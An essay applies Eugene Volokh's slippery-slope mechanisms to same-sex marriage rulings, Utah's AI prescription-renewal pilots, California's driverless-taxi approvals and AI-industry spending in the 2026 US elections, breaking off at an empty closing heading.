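In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck used the case to test whether an official decision changes people's views. Before the ruling, they had more than 1,600 people read one of two versions of a news article, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. One version said the Court was likely to rule in favour. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017) reports that presenting a favourable ruling as likely made people perceive more public support for gay marriage and become more supportive themselves.

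They also surveyed 1,063 people five times around the actual ruling. This time people's own opinions didn't change over five months, but their estimates of other people's support jumped. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the jump was twice the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years and occurred among both liberals and conservatives.

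The survey deserves more weight than the experiment because it followed people through a real decision, and it counts against the idea that people simply adopt the law's view. But by 2015 Americans had argued about same-sex marriage for years, and most had little need of the Court's help to form an opinion. Volokh's first conjecture would predict little change in that case.

A change in perceived support could make B more likely even if nobody's view of B improves. A legislator who thinks the public has accepted A may be less afraid to propose B, and an opponent who believes she is in a small minority may not bother to object.

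The psychologist Eric Hehman and his colleagues found changes in people's own attitudes. Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004, and 34 other states and Washington, D.C., followed before the Supreme Court ruled, so the researchers could compare trends in anti-gay bias before and after each state acted. Bias fell more sharply in states that had legalised it themselves, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* Those states may have acted because attitudes were already improving, and the researchers accept that attitudes and laws may reinforce each other. Courthouse News also reports growing hostility in some states, especially after the federal ruling. The researchers suggest that people may react against a law they see as imposed on them.

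There is some evidence of backlash abroad too. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, used European Social Survey data from Israel, where chance more or less determined whether people heard about the American ruling before they answered. The news made Israeli attitudes towards homosexuality more hostile. This is a working paper, and a foreign court's rulings give Israelis little guidance on what is right at home. Still, if approving A can turn people against both A and B, an opponent of B may sometimes gain from A.

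### How A can make B look moderate or successful

Approval can also change which options people compare. Suppose there is no handgun ban (0), and the alternatives are a ban on small, cheap handguns (A) and a ban on all handguns (B). B looks extreme. Once A is law, people may stop discussing 0, and someone may propose a ban on all firearms (C), which would make B the middle option.

Volokh cites an experiment on extremeness aversion, the tendency to prefer a middle option to an extreme one. When people chose between a cheap camera and a mid-level one, 50% thought the mid-level camera was the better deal. A second group was also offered an expensive camera, and they preferred the mid-level camera to the cheap one by more than 2.5 to 1. Other researchers found the same effect in mock juries. But the experimenters added the expensive camera themselves. In politics, somebody may propose a more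 extreme policy, C, whether or not A has passed, and B will then look more moderate anyway.

People may also support B because they think A worked better than it did. Crime might fall after a new gun law because the population is ageing, and voters who credit the law may then want a stricter one. Volokh calls this the erroneous evaluation slope. He suggests asking whether some other trend could produce the gains, whether the measurements miss costs or exaggerate benefits, and whether the evaluators are competent and impartial. It also helps to know whether people have misjudged similar policies before. Opponents of B may be able to reduce the risk by insisting on a sound evaluation while A is still under debate and A's supporters need their votes. If A's harms are easier to see than its benefits, people will instead underrate A and be less likely to support B.

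### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state waived some of its rules for 12 months to test the system. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Patients choose from about 190 medicines, answer some questions and pay $4. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

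The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If that proves safe, doctors review renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third phase they check only a random sample. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the thresholds as 250 requests in each group of medicines for the first phase and 1,000 for the second.

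People could read this approval narrowly, as permission for AI to repeat a decision a doctor has already made while other doctors check its work. They could also read it broadly, as permission for AI to make prescribing decisions when the risk is low. The state's announcement supports both readings, since it limited the pilot to renewals but also called it an emerging model that "could reshape access to care". Some coverage encouraged the broad reading. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* opened by describing renewals "without physician involvement" and only later explained that doctors were reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

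In October, Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to prescribe acne treatments to patients who had no earlier prescription for them, a step that only the broad reading supports. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot covers eight creams and gels. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then check at least 10% each month. Less than six months earlier, the state had assured its Medical Licensing Board that Doctronic's AI was "strictly prohibited" from initiating new prescriptions. Utah kept that promise, but the promise covered only Doctronic and did not limit what the state would allow other companies to do.

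It is less clear that approving the renewals changed anyone's mind about new prescriptions. The same state office agreed to both pilots under a 2024 law that lets it test AI in any industry, so it may have been willing to allow acne prescriptions all along. The approval did not persuade most of the licensing board, since 11 of its 14 members asked the state in April to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused but dropped two drugs from the list.

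The board's complaints seem to have affected the newer pilots. Nolla met the board before winning approval, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews. According to Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, a third company, August AI, got permission to renew prescriptions under clearer liability terms, with better links to health records and an outside evaluation. Utah widened what AI may do while tightening some of the supervision. If approval had simply made everyone more relaxed, the newer pilots would probably have had fewer conditions.

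### Proposals that followed the pilot

The Utah office also recommends changes to state law based on what it learns from its pilots. In November, it and a state representative published a draft bill on clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the bill would keep systems that act before a clinician's review inside the state's temporary testing programme. Checking a sample of the results, as Doctronic's doctors would do in the third phase, would not count as "meaningful review". The company controlling such a system could also face malpractice claims as if it were a health care provider. The bill is the later proposal most directly linked to the pilot, and it is partly meant to stop a broad reading of the pilot from becoming general law.

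Other proposals go further. Senator Bill Cassidy's draft would have Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft that state legislators could copy, would recognise autonomous AI as a type of health care provider. Doctronic's founders were already talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri in January, before the pilot had produced any useful results, so the only evidence they could have offered from Utah was the state's approval.

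A proposal can resemble the pilot without having been influenced by it. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), another model bill, comes with an argument that telemedicine, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all advanced through supervised practice, and that AI can do the same. This argument turns several much older approvals into a general principle that medicine can safely admit newcomers who start under supervision. The principle leaves out differences between these cases and AI, such as the fact that a nurse practitioner can examine a patient and can lose her licence.

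### Judging the pilot by its results

Utah's results so far are moderately encouraging. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information about the others. At those rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals out of every 1,000 requests, and doctors would want more information about roughly 65 of them. If the state removes the advance review, these are the renewals it would most need to monitor.

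However, the doctors judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem it never asked about. The agreement rate is therefore of little use for detecting such problems. Drug Topics (2026) points out that the system can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. In May the state office considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records.

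The AI also does not deserve credit for the pilot's early safety record, because a clinician still had to authorise every request at that stage. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. By September the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. Even if all of those went well, the true rate of serious incidents could be as high as 1 in 200, or 500 a year at 100,000 annual renewals. This estimate uses the usual upper limit after a clean record, which is about three divided by the number of cases.

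The people who report the results also have reasons to want good ones. Doctronic supplies the monthly data, and the state office must foster innovation as well as protect the public. Before launch, the company told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but those cases were not renewals. The state office did say in its update that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The outside evaluators it announced in October are close to what Volokh recommends, though opponents would have had more power to insist on them before the first approval.

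Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warns that vendors may change an AI tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. People would then be treating the approval of one version as evidence about another, so even an accurate evaluation of the first version could mislead them.

### How well AI fits the four conjectures

AI prescribing fits the conjecture about complexity best. Most patients can't judge whether a system will spot a dangerous drug interaction, so they have good reason to rely on somebody else's judgement. Many probably had no settled view about AI renewals before they heard of them, which fits the first conjecture too, although doctors often have strong views. It is hard to say whether voters will be pragmatic. A cheap refill appeals to practical people, but Utah's approval won't persuade someone who believes that only a human should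 practise medicine.

Low public trust probably weakens the effect of official approval, although a patient who is nervous about AI but trusts the regulator might find approval especially reassuring. Volokh expects a law to change few minds if the public sees it as a deal for special interests. Utah announced the pilot as a "partnership" with Doctronic, and the licensing board complained that "AI or other financial motivations" had come before safety. Someone who trusts doctors more than state officials could reasonably treat the board's objection as better evidence than the approval.

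How much people infer may also depend on what they know about a system's mistakes. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. That rose to 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when people also learned that half the system's flags were false alarms. The comparison is loose, because these people were drawing conclusions from a machine's warning, not from a law. But the result suggests that officials who want people to read an approval narrowly should publish the system's error rate with it.

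## When each step is too small to be worth opposing

People can also let B through without coming to like it, because they never gave the steps towards it much thought. Volokh calls this a small-change tolerance slope. It occurs when people would have opposed a move from 0 to B in a single step, but don't bother to oppose each smaller step.

Volokh's example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles in a place that already bans some kinds of gun. The rifles are rare, and you don't know anyone who owns one. Nobody claims the ban would do much to reduce crime or to weaken gun rights. He expects most people to say they don't much care.

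### Why people let small steps pass

Apathy is the simplest reason people don't oppose small steps. They have little time for politics and would rather spend it on a few big changes than on many small ones. A voter who is mildly against the rifle ban won't feel strongly enough to do anything about it.

If she does need an opinion, she may adopt the view of politicians, newspapers or interest groups she usually trusts. Volokh thinks she would be less likely to do this if the proposal banned dozens of kinds of gun that a fifth of the population owned, because she would have a reason to work out her own view.

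She may also not want to look extreme. A neighbour who gives money to a campaign about .50-calibre rifles and chooses candidates by their position on the issue will probably seem a bit obsessive, and people who like to think of themselves as moderate don't want to seem that way. Supporters of the ban who find the present situation intolerable may not mind how they look, so they campaign for it even when its opponents are reluctant to campaign against it.

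Finally, she may never hear about the later steps, because journalists prefer a new development to the latest in a long series. Volokh suggests that it would be hard to interest them in a story about the sixth or seventh step.

A voter can behave in all of these ways and still hate the idea of a total gun ban as much as ever. Even when she adopts someone else's opinion, she applies it only to the current proposal. Each new proposal starts where the last one ended, so it looks as small as the one before.

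Apathy can help either side of the gun control debate, since people who ignore a small ban may also ignore a small repeal. But it favours a committed minority, which can win if the majority cares less. Deference helps whichever side trusted institutions support. Volokh's examples of groups at a disadvantage are gun owners in a state where the media favour gun control more than the public does, and supporters of abortion rights in a state where their opponents are better organised.

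There isn't much evidence on how often this happens. Volokh quotes Barbara Fass, a mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault weapons and said that such bans had to come one step at a time. She thought gun-rights groups feared that people would notice only after the law had gone further than most Americans wanted. Volokh leaves open whether she was right about the public. He also accepts that several small steps may sometimes meet more total opposition than one large step, which seems plausible because each step gives opponents another chance to recruit and raise money.

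### When ignoring each step is reasonable

Suppose a change comes in five steps, each of which would cost an objector $2. Opposing any one of them would take time and effort worth $3 to her, so she ignores all five and loses $10. If somebody had proposed the whole change at once, she would have put in the $3 worth of effort to prevent that loss.

Opposing all five steps separately would cost 15, so if the steps are unrelated, she does best to ignore them. But stopping the first step may also make the others less likely. If the first step raises the chance of each of the other four by *p*, opposing it saves her 2 + 8*p*, which is more than 3 when *p* is above 12.5%. At the fourth step, only one more remains, so *p* has to be above 50%. At the fifth, she has no reason to oppose the step, even though it completes the change she would have paid to stop.

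These figures apply only if her opposition always succeeds. If it succeeds half the time, she should oppose the first step only when *p* is above 50%.

Few people will do this calculation for every proposal. Volokh suggests they might, in some areas, adopt a presumption against even small changes and drop it when a change has great benefits. The presumption would save time and give them an answer to anyone who calls them extreme. It would also make them oppose some harmless steps that would not have led to further ones.

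### Salami tactics

Sometimes an opponent makes the steps small on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, says a child must have invented these "salami tactics". The child is told not to go in the water, so he sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, then he wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Schelling was writing about the Cold War. Governments promise to defend a border, but none will start a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered across it. Trespasses below some threshold don't trigger the promise, and usually nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. An adversary can test it with a small trespass. If he meets resistance, he says it was an accident and withdraws without embarrassment. If he doesn't, he carries on and treats the first trespass as a precedent.

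The child watches his parents and chooses each step according to what they will tolerate. Small-change tolerance can work without anyone planning the steps. Five legislators who have never met could propose the five steps in the example, each for their own reasons. A planner would have to divide the change into at least four equal steps, because with three the objector would lose 3.33 from each and would fight them.

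Schelling notes that salami tactics don't always work, as when the Soviet Union misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba. He suggests that a country that can't defend every detail of a commitment may benefit from a reputation for sometimes being unreasonable about small things. Such a reputation could deter an adversary who is calculating how far he can go, but it would do much less to prevent a series of steps that nobody planned.

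### Driverless taxis in California

California has approved driverless cars in many steps. The state legislature allowed companies to test them with a human driver in 2012, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for such tests in 2014, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In April 2018 the DMV began to allow testing and commercial use without a driver. That autumn Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, got a permit to test driverless cars in parts of Mountain View and four nearby towns.

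A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The DMV decides whether the cars are safe on public roads and where they may drive, while the commission looks at passenger safety. The commission set its rules for fares in 2020 and approved the first paid driverless service in June 2022, from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. Waymo's approvals came later.

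| Commission's decision | Where Waymo could charge for driverless rides | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, by vote | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Long public hearing, 3–1 vote, then a lawsuit by San Francisco |
| March 2024, by staff | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | Five protests, then requests for the commissioners to review the decision |
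| May 2025, by staff | More of the Peninsula, including San José | None |
| August 2026, by staff | Much more of northern and southern California, including San Diego | Two protests |

The 2023 decision was a large step, and people noticed it. *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) cites a report that the commissioners heard six and a half hours of public comment before they voted to let Cruise and Waymo expand. San Francisco (2023) then filed a motion asking the commission to suspend Waymo's approval, which set no limits on area, hours or the number of cars.

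Formal protests did become rarer after that. In its letter approving the Los Angeles expansion, the California Public Utilities Commission (2024) counted five protests and 81 supportive responses. In its next letter, the commission (2025) counted no protests and 23 supportive responses. For the 2026 expansion, which covered a much larger area, there were two protests and 29 supportive responses. Supporters wrote less often too, so both sides may have lost interest as the steps accumulated.

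### Why the protests declined

Opponents had good reason to think protesting was pointless. The commissioners voted on Waymo's first approval, but staff could approve expansions after checking only that the company's passenger safety plan met the existing rules. San Mateo County complained about this "quick and simplified" process in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is cleared to launch robotaxi service in Los Angeles* (2024).

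San Diego's transit agency ran into the same problem two years later. It argued that stalled cars could block its trolleys, that Waymo would harm the taxi trade, and that cities should have a say. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) answers that road safety is the DMV's responsibility and that a protest can't reopen policies the commission settled in 2020. In the five-step example, this would be like keeping the cost of opposing a step at 3 but cutting the chance of success to almost zero. The earlier decisions made expansion legally easier, so this part of the case is closer to a cost-lowering slope than to apathy.

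Some opponents acted outside the commission, so a count of protests filed there leaves out their efforts. San Francisco sued, and Autobody News' *California Commission Approves Waymo Robotaxi Expansion* reports that a state senator, Dave Cortese, was considering bringing back a bill to give local governments control over driverless cars. In 2024 the legislature responded to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials with a law that requires companies to keep an emergency phone line and lets police issue notices when a driverless car breaks traffic law.

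The expansions were also not small changes for the people they newly affected. San Diego residents went from having no driverless taxis to the prospect of a fleet, and most of the protests came from places that were about to get the service or more of it. Small-change tolerance better fits San Francisco's residents, who have watched the service grow for years.

Even there, people noticed when something went wrong. In early 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo car, as Smart Cities Dive reported. In 2025 a Waymo killed a well-known cat in the Mission District, and a city supervisor called for residents to have more say, according to KTVU's *Waymo in Wine Country*. The DMV approved Waymo's big expansion within weeks of that. Journalists may lose interest by the sixth approval, but they still cover the cars. Public attention seems to have followed accidents more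 than permits, which only partly fits Volokh's prediction.

### Steps that regulators took back

Regulators have also reversed some of the steps. Within days of the 2023 vote, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver knocked her into its path. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never got them back.

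At the time, the DMV could formally penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. New rules in April 2026 let it restrict a company's area, hours, road types or number of cars instead. The same rules opened California's roads to driverless heavy trucks, so the DMV widened access and tightened supervision at the same time, much as Utah did with AI prescribing.

Within months, the California DMV used the new kind of restriction on Waymo, barring its driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* explains that three cars had entered a closed construction zone, even though Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. The cars can return to California's freeways once the company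 shows that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV's response to these later mistakes shows that not everyone had stopped paying attention.

The gradual expansion also doesn't show that Waymo was using salami tactics. In 2018 its executives wrote that they would start in a limited territory and expand "as we gain confidence and experience", according to Automotive Fleet. A company trying to keep each step too small to provoke public opposition might do that, but so would a cautious one, and Waymo announced the plan at the start. California itself now requires some gradual steps. Under its 2026 rules, a company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can get a driverless permit.

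### Inattention or informed consent?

Waymo's safety record may have satisfied people who said nothing about the expansions, but it can't explain much of the silence in 2023. Commissioner John Reynolds said in a California Public Utilities Commission statement that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers. Anyone content at that point was trusting the regulators or the promise of the technology.

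By 2026, Waymo had a real safety record that people could consider before consenting to its expansion. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it added cars. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). *California to Waymo* (2026), in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes recorded in California that year by 19 November. But Waymo runs by far the largest service, and crash counts are hard to interpret without knowing the miles driven or who was at fault.

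A good safety record doesn't show that people knew about it. Researchers could survey Californians on whether they had heard of the 2026 expansion and what they knew about the crash rate, then ask whether they approved. The public's silence would look like informed consent if those who knew most were also the most content, and like inattention if most people hadn't heard of the expansion and objected when told.

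An experiment could test the mechanism more directly by asking half of a sample about the latest expansion alone and the other half about the whole change since 2018, from test cars in five towns to paid driverless taxis across much of the state. If small-change tolerance is at work, the second group should be much more opposed. If people accept the whole change too, the small steps haven't led them to anything they would have refused, even if they barely noticed each one.

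The existing evidence is much weaker. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reports that most Americans are unwilling to ride in a driverless car, but someone can refuse to ride and still be happy for others to. In May 2026, the commission reopened comments on Waymo's plan for ten days. That same month, Waymo paused its freeway rides because of mistakes in construction zones and stopped service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were driving into flooded streets. Nobody protested, but that may not mean nobody was paying attention, because the new material in the plan was about unaccompanied children and major disruptions, and the commission had no power to judge the cars' driving.

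Eight supporters, including groups for blind people, cyclists and opponents of drunk driving, did write in with reasons, and they seem to have consented knowingly. They are also the kind of organised supporters who, according to Volokh, tend to win when most people don't care much.

Silence would be better evidence of consent if objecting were easy and had a fair chance of success. If Cortese's proposal became law, cities could refuse driverless taxis. If few did, it would be much harder to argue that Californians had stayed silent only because they hadn't noticed.

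## When a first step creates supporters for the next

In a political-power slope, the first step creates more organised supporters of the next or leaves them with fewer opponents. Organised supporters have an advantage when most people don't care much about the issue.

Volokh imagines that Congress legalises the sale of marijuana (A) but keeps a ban on advertising it. A multi-billion-dollar industry becomes legal and probably grows. If advertising would be profitable, the companies will lobby Congress to allow it (B), donate to sympathetic candidates and organise marijuana users. Their employees will tend to support them, and legislators from states that grow the crop will listen to them. Someone who voted for legal sales without advertising now faces an opponent that barely existed at the time of the vote.

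### A handgun ban that wins without converts

The mechanism also works without money. Suppose half of voters own guns and oppose a total handgun ban (B) by 80% to 20%, while the other half don't own guns and favour the ban by 75% to 25%. The legislature then requires new buyers to take a slow and expensive safety course (A). Many existing owners support the requirement because it seems reasonable and doesn't affect them. Over the years, some owners die or move away, and the people who replace them are less likely to buy a gun.

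| | Owners | Non-owners | Against the ban | For the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety course | 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Some years after | 40% | 60% | 47% | 53% |

When owners fall from 50% to 40% of voters, opposition falls from (50% × 0.80) + (50% × 0.25) = 52.5% to (40% × 0.80) + (60% × 0.25) = 47%, although nobody has changed their mind. The ban gets a majority once owners fall below about 45% of voters. If it needed 55% of the vote, as in the camera example, owners would have to fall to about 36%.

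Volokh admits that the example works only if owners and non-owners disagree sharply. If owners opposed the ban by only 60% to 40%, and non-owners favoured it by only 55% to 45%, then 52.5% of voters would oppose the ban in the first vote, and 51% would still oppose it after the same fall in ownership.

Owning a gun must also affect what people think of the ban. If the course mostly deters people who would have favoured the ban even as gun owners, there will be fewer owners but about as many opponents.

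The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* lists five ways in which a decision can shift political strength:

- It changes the voting rules. If non-citizens can vote, for example, they may vote for more benefits for non-citizens.
- It changes who moves in or out. New houses in a rural area may bring in voters from the city.
- It changes who takes part in campaigns, for instance by limiting what companies or unions may spend, or by creating an industry that wants to spend.
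- It changes how many people feel personally affected. Parents who use school vouchers will defend them, and a benefit that only poor people receive has fewer defenders than one that everybody receives.
- It changes how easily a group can organise, or how credible it seems. When marijuana is illegal, users may not dare to speak up for it.

AI deployment fits the third and fourth best, since it creates companies with money to spend and people who use their products.

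### Programmes that build their own support

Political scientists call this kind of process "policy feedback". Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, distinguishes two forms. Policies give people resources and incentives to act politically, and they give people information that shapes how they see politics. The second form resembles the attitude-altering slope, so the political-power slope mostly concerns the first.

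In one example, which Pierson takes from Theda Skocpol's history of American Civil War pensions, veterans organised to demand further improvements after Congress first made the pensions more generous. In Sweden, trade unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, attracted members by selling health insurance, first because the government offered too little and later to fill the gaps in Medicare.

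A policy can also lead its opponents to organise. In the early 1970s, Congress passed regulations that applied to many industries. Executives noticed how much they had in common and founded or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable to represent them. People who supported those rules and hoped eventually for stricter ones had helped to create a stronger opponent.

Pierson warned that such cases were only illustrations, and that nobody knew how common the effect was. Suzanne Mettler and Joe Soss similarly complained in *The Consequences of Public Policy for Democratic Citizenship* that political scientists knew far more about how the public influences policy than about the reverse.

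*Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen, 2019) reviewed 65 published studies and found that the effects varied a great deal, but were larger for political participation than for attitudes. This fits better with the idea that a programme gets people to vote or organise than with the idea that it persuades them to support it. But most of the studies surveyed people at a single point in time, so it is hard to tell whether a programme changed its users or attracted people who were already different. We also can't infer from participation what people will ask for. The veterans wanted more of what they already had, which is little evidence that a programme's supporters would push for a different kind of B.

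### Political momentum

A first step, A, can also make a later step, B, more likely when no group's actual political strength has changed. In 1991 the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, and Charles Schumer, then a congressman, declared that the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Suppose gun-control groups had next proposed a handgun register. If that proposal would have failed the day before the Brady vote, it isn't obvious why it should do any better the day after.

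Volokh explains momentum by noting that legislators don't know how many votes they would lose by opposing the NRA. Polls are of limited use because they don't show how strongly voters feel or what they will think after both sides have advertised. A legislator therefore treats the last fight as evidence about the next one. She infers from A that the policy's backers are hard to beat, and may vote for B even if she thinks it a bad idea, whereas in an attitude-altering slope she infers from A that the policy is good.

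How much she should infer from a lobby's win depends on how hard the fight was. Suppose she thinks a lobby is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that strong lobbies win 80% of close fights while weak ones win 40%. A win in a close fight should raise her confidence that the lobby is strong from 50% to 67%, and a loss should cut it to 25%. But if the fight was so easy that strong and weak lobbies would each win it 90% of the time, a win should leave her confidence at 50%.

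Activists and donors make similar guesses about who will win, because they would rather support a contest that either side could win than a lost cause or a certain victory. Successful movements also rarely disband. Their paid staff want to keep their jobs, so the movements will probably find something else to propose.

One remedy in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* is to pair a new gun restriction with the relaxation of an existing one, so that neither side looks like the winner. A half-measure wouldn't achieve this because it still moves policy in one direction. Volokh also thinks it can be reasonable to oppose even a modest proposal because its supporters want something more radical, although this may look rude.

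### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and investors that profit from AI now spend heavily on American elections, much as Volokh expected a marijuana industry to do. They do it mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, launched months later to support stricter rules.

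Estimates of the money depend on what they include. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found in official filings that Leading the Future and its affiliates had $49.6 million in cash at the start of 2026. The committee told NOTUS (2026) that it had $70 million, a figure that included nonprofit groups.

| | Position on AI | Money | Result in November 2026 |
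|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules | At least $54 million spent | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Meta's four super PACs | AI-friendly candidates | $65 million from Meta, of which $25 million went back | No comparable count |

The spending and results for the two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Meta's figures come from the New York Times, as cited in The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which dates the refunds to July and August. Meta called them "adjustments" and did not explain further.

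Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised came from Anthropic. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gift to the nonprofit could not pay for election campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

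These figures are only partly evidence of a political-power slope. Meta and the largest investors were rich before they sold any AI, so deployment mainly gave them a reason to spend on politics, rather than the money to do it. Anthropic's money comes from AI, but it supports a group that wants tighter rules. Someone who approved the sale of AI models because they expected the companies to stay out of politics would have been wrong, but they couldn't have predicted from the money alone whether the spending would favor looser or tighter rules.

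### What the elections told legislators

Leading the Future seems to have tried to build momentum. In April 2026 it told Fox News that wins in earlier primaries had allowed it to expand. Sacha Haworth said the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Haworth opposes the network and runs the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, so her account of its motives needs some caution.

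The network's best chance came in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. It spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and a legislator elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that writing an AI law was dangerous for her career. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was poor evidence that voters disliked regulation.

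The victory also mobilised safety advocates, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million donation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Something similar happened to the regulators of the 1970s, but here the industry had prompted its own critics to organise.

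By the general election, the AI networks had mostly pulled back. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A legislator can learn very little from Leading the Future's 41 wins, because many of the candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Comparing its 85% win rate with Public First's 59% isn't useful either.

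The network's largest gamble failed. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. He then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that some of the industry's advertisements in Texas didn't mention AI. Such advertisements might help a friendly candidate win, but they can't provide much of a mandate for lighter regulation.

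Any momentum after November favoured AI's critics. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expected members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, whether or not they campaigned on AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) describe strong national headwinds against Republicans in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and Axios had concluded in July, in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Legislators who credit the whole result to AI will overestimate the critics' strength, but that mistake could still affect how they vote.

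### What lobbying can block

Losing elections may hurt the AI industry less than it seems, because lobbyists often only need to block legislation. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The industry could therefore block a bill with 41 senators, most of whom it would not have needed to elect.

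Many of the later steps that people fear need no new law. If a company may already let an AI system act without human sign-off, it can do so while Congress is deadlocked. But Congress would have to pass Leading the Future's national rulebook, and there the same 60-vote requirement helps the network's opponents. The political-power slope is therefore more plausible for wider autonomy, which the industry can protect by blocking rules, than for the law the network campaigned for.

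### People who use AI

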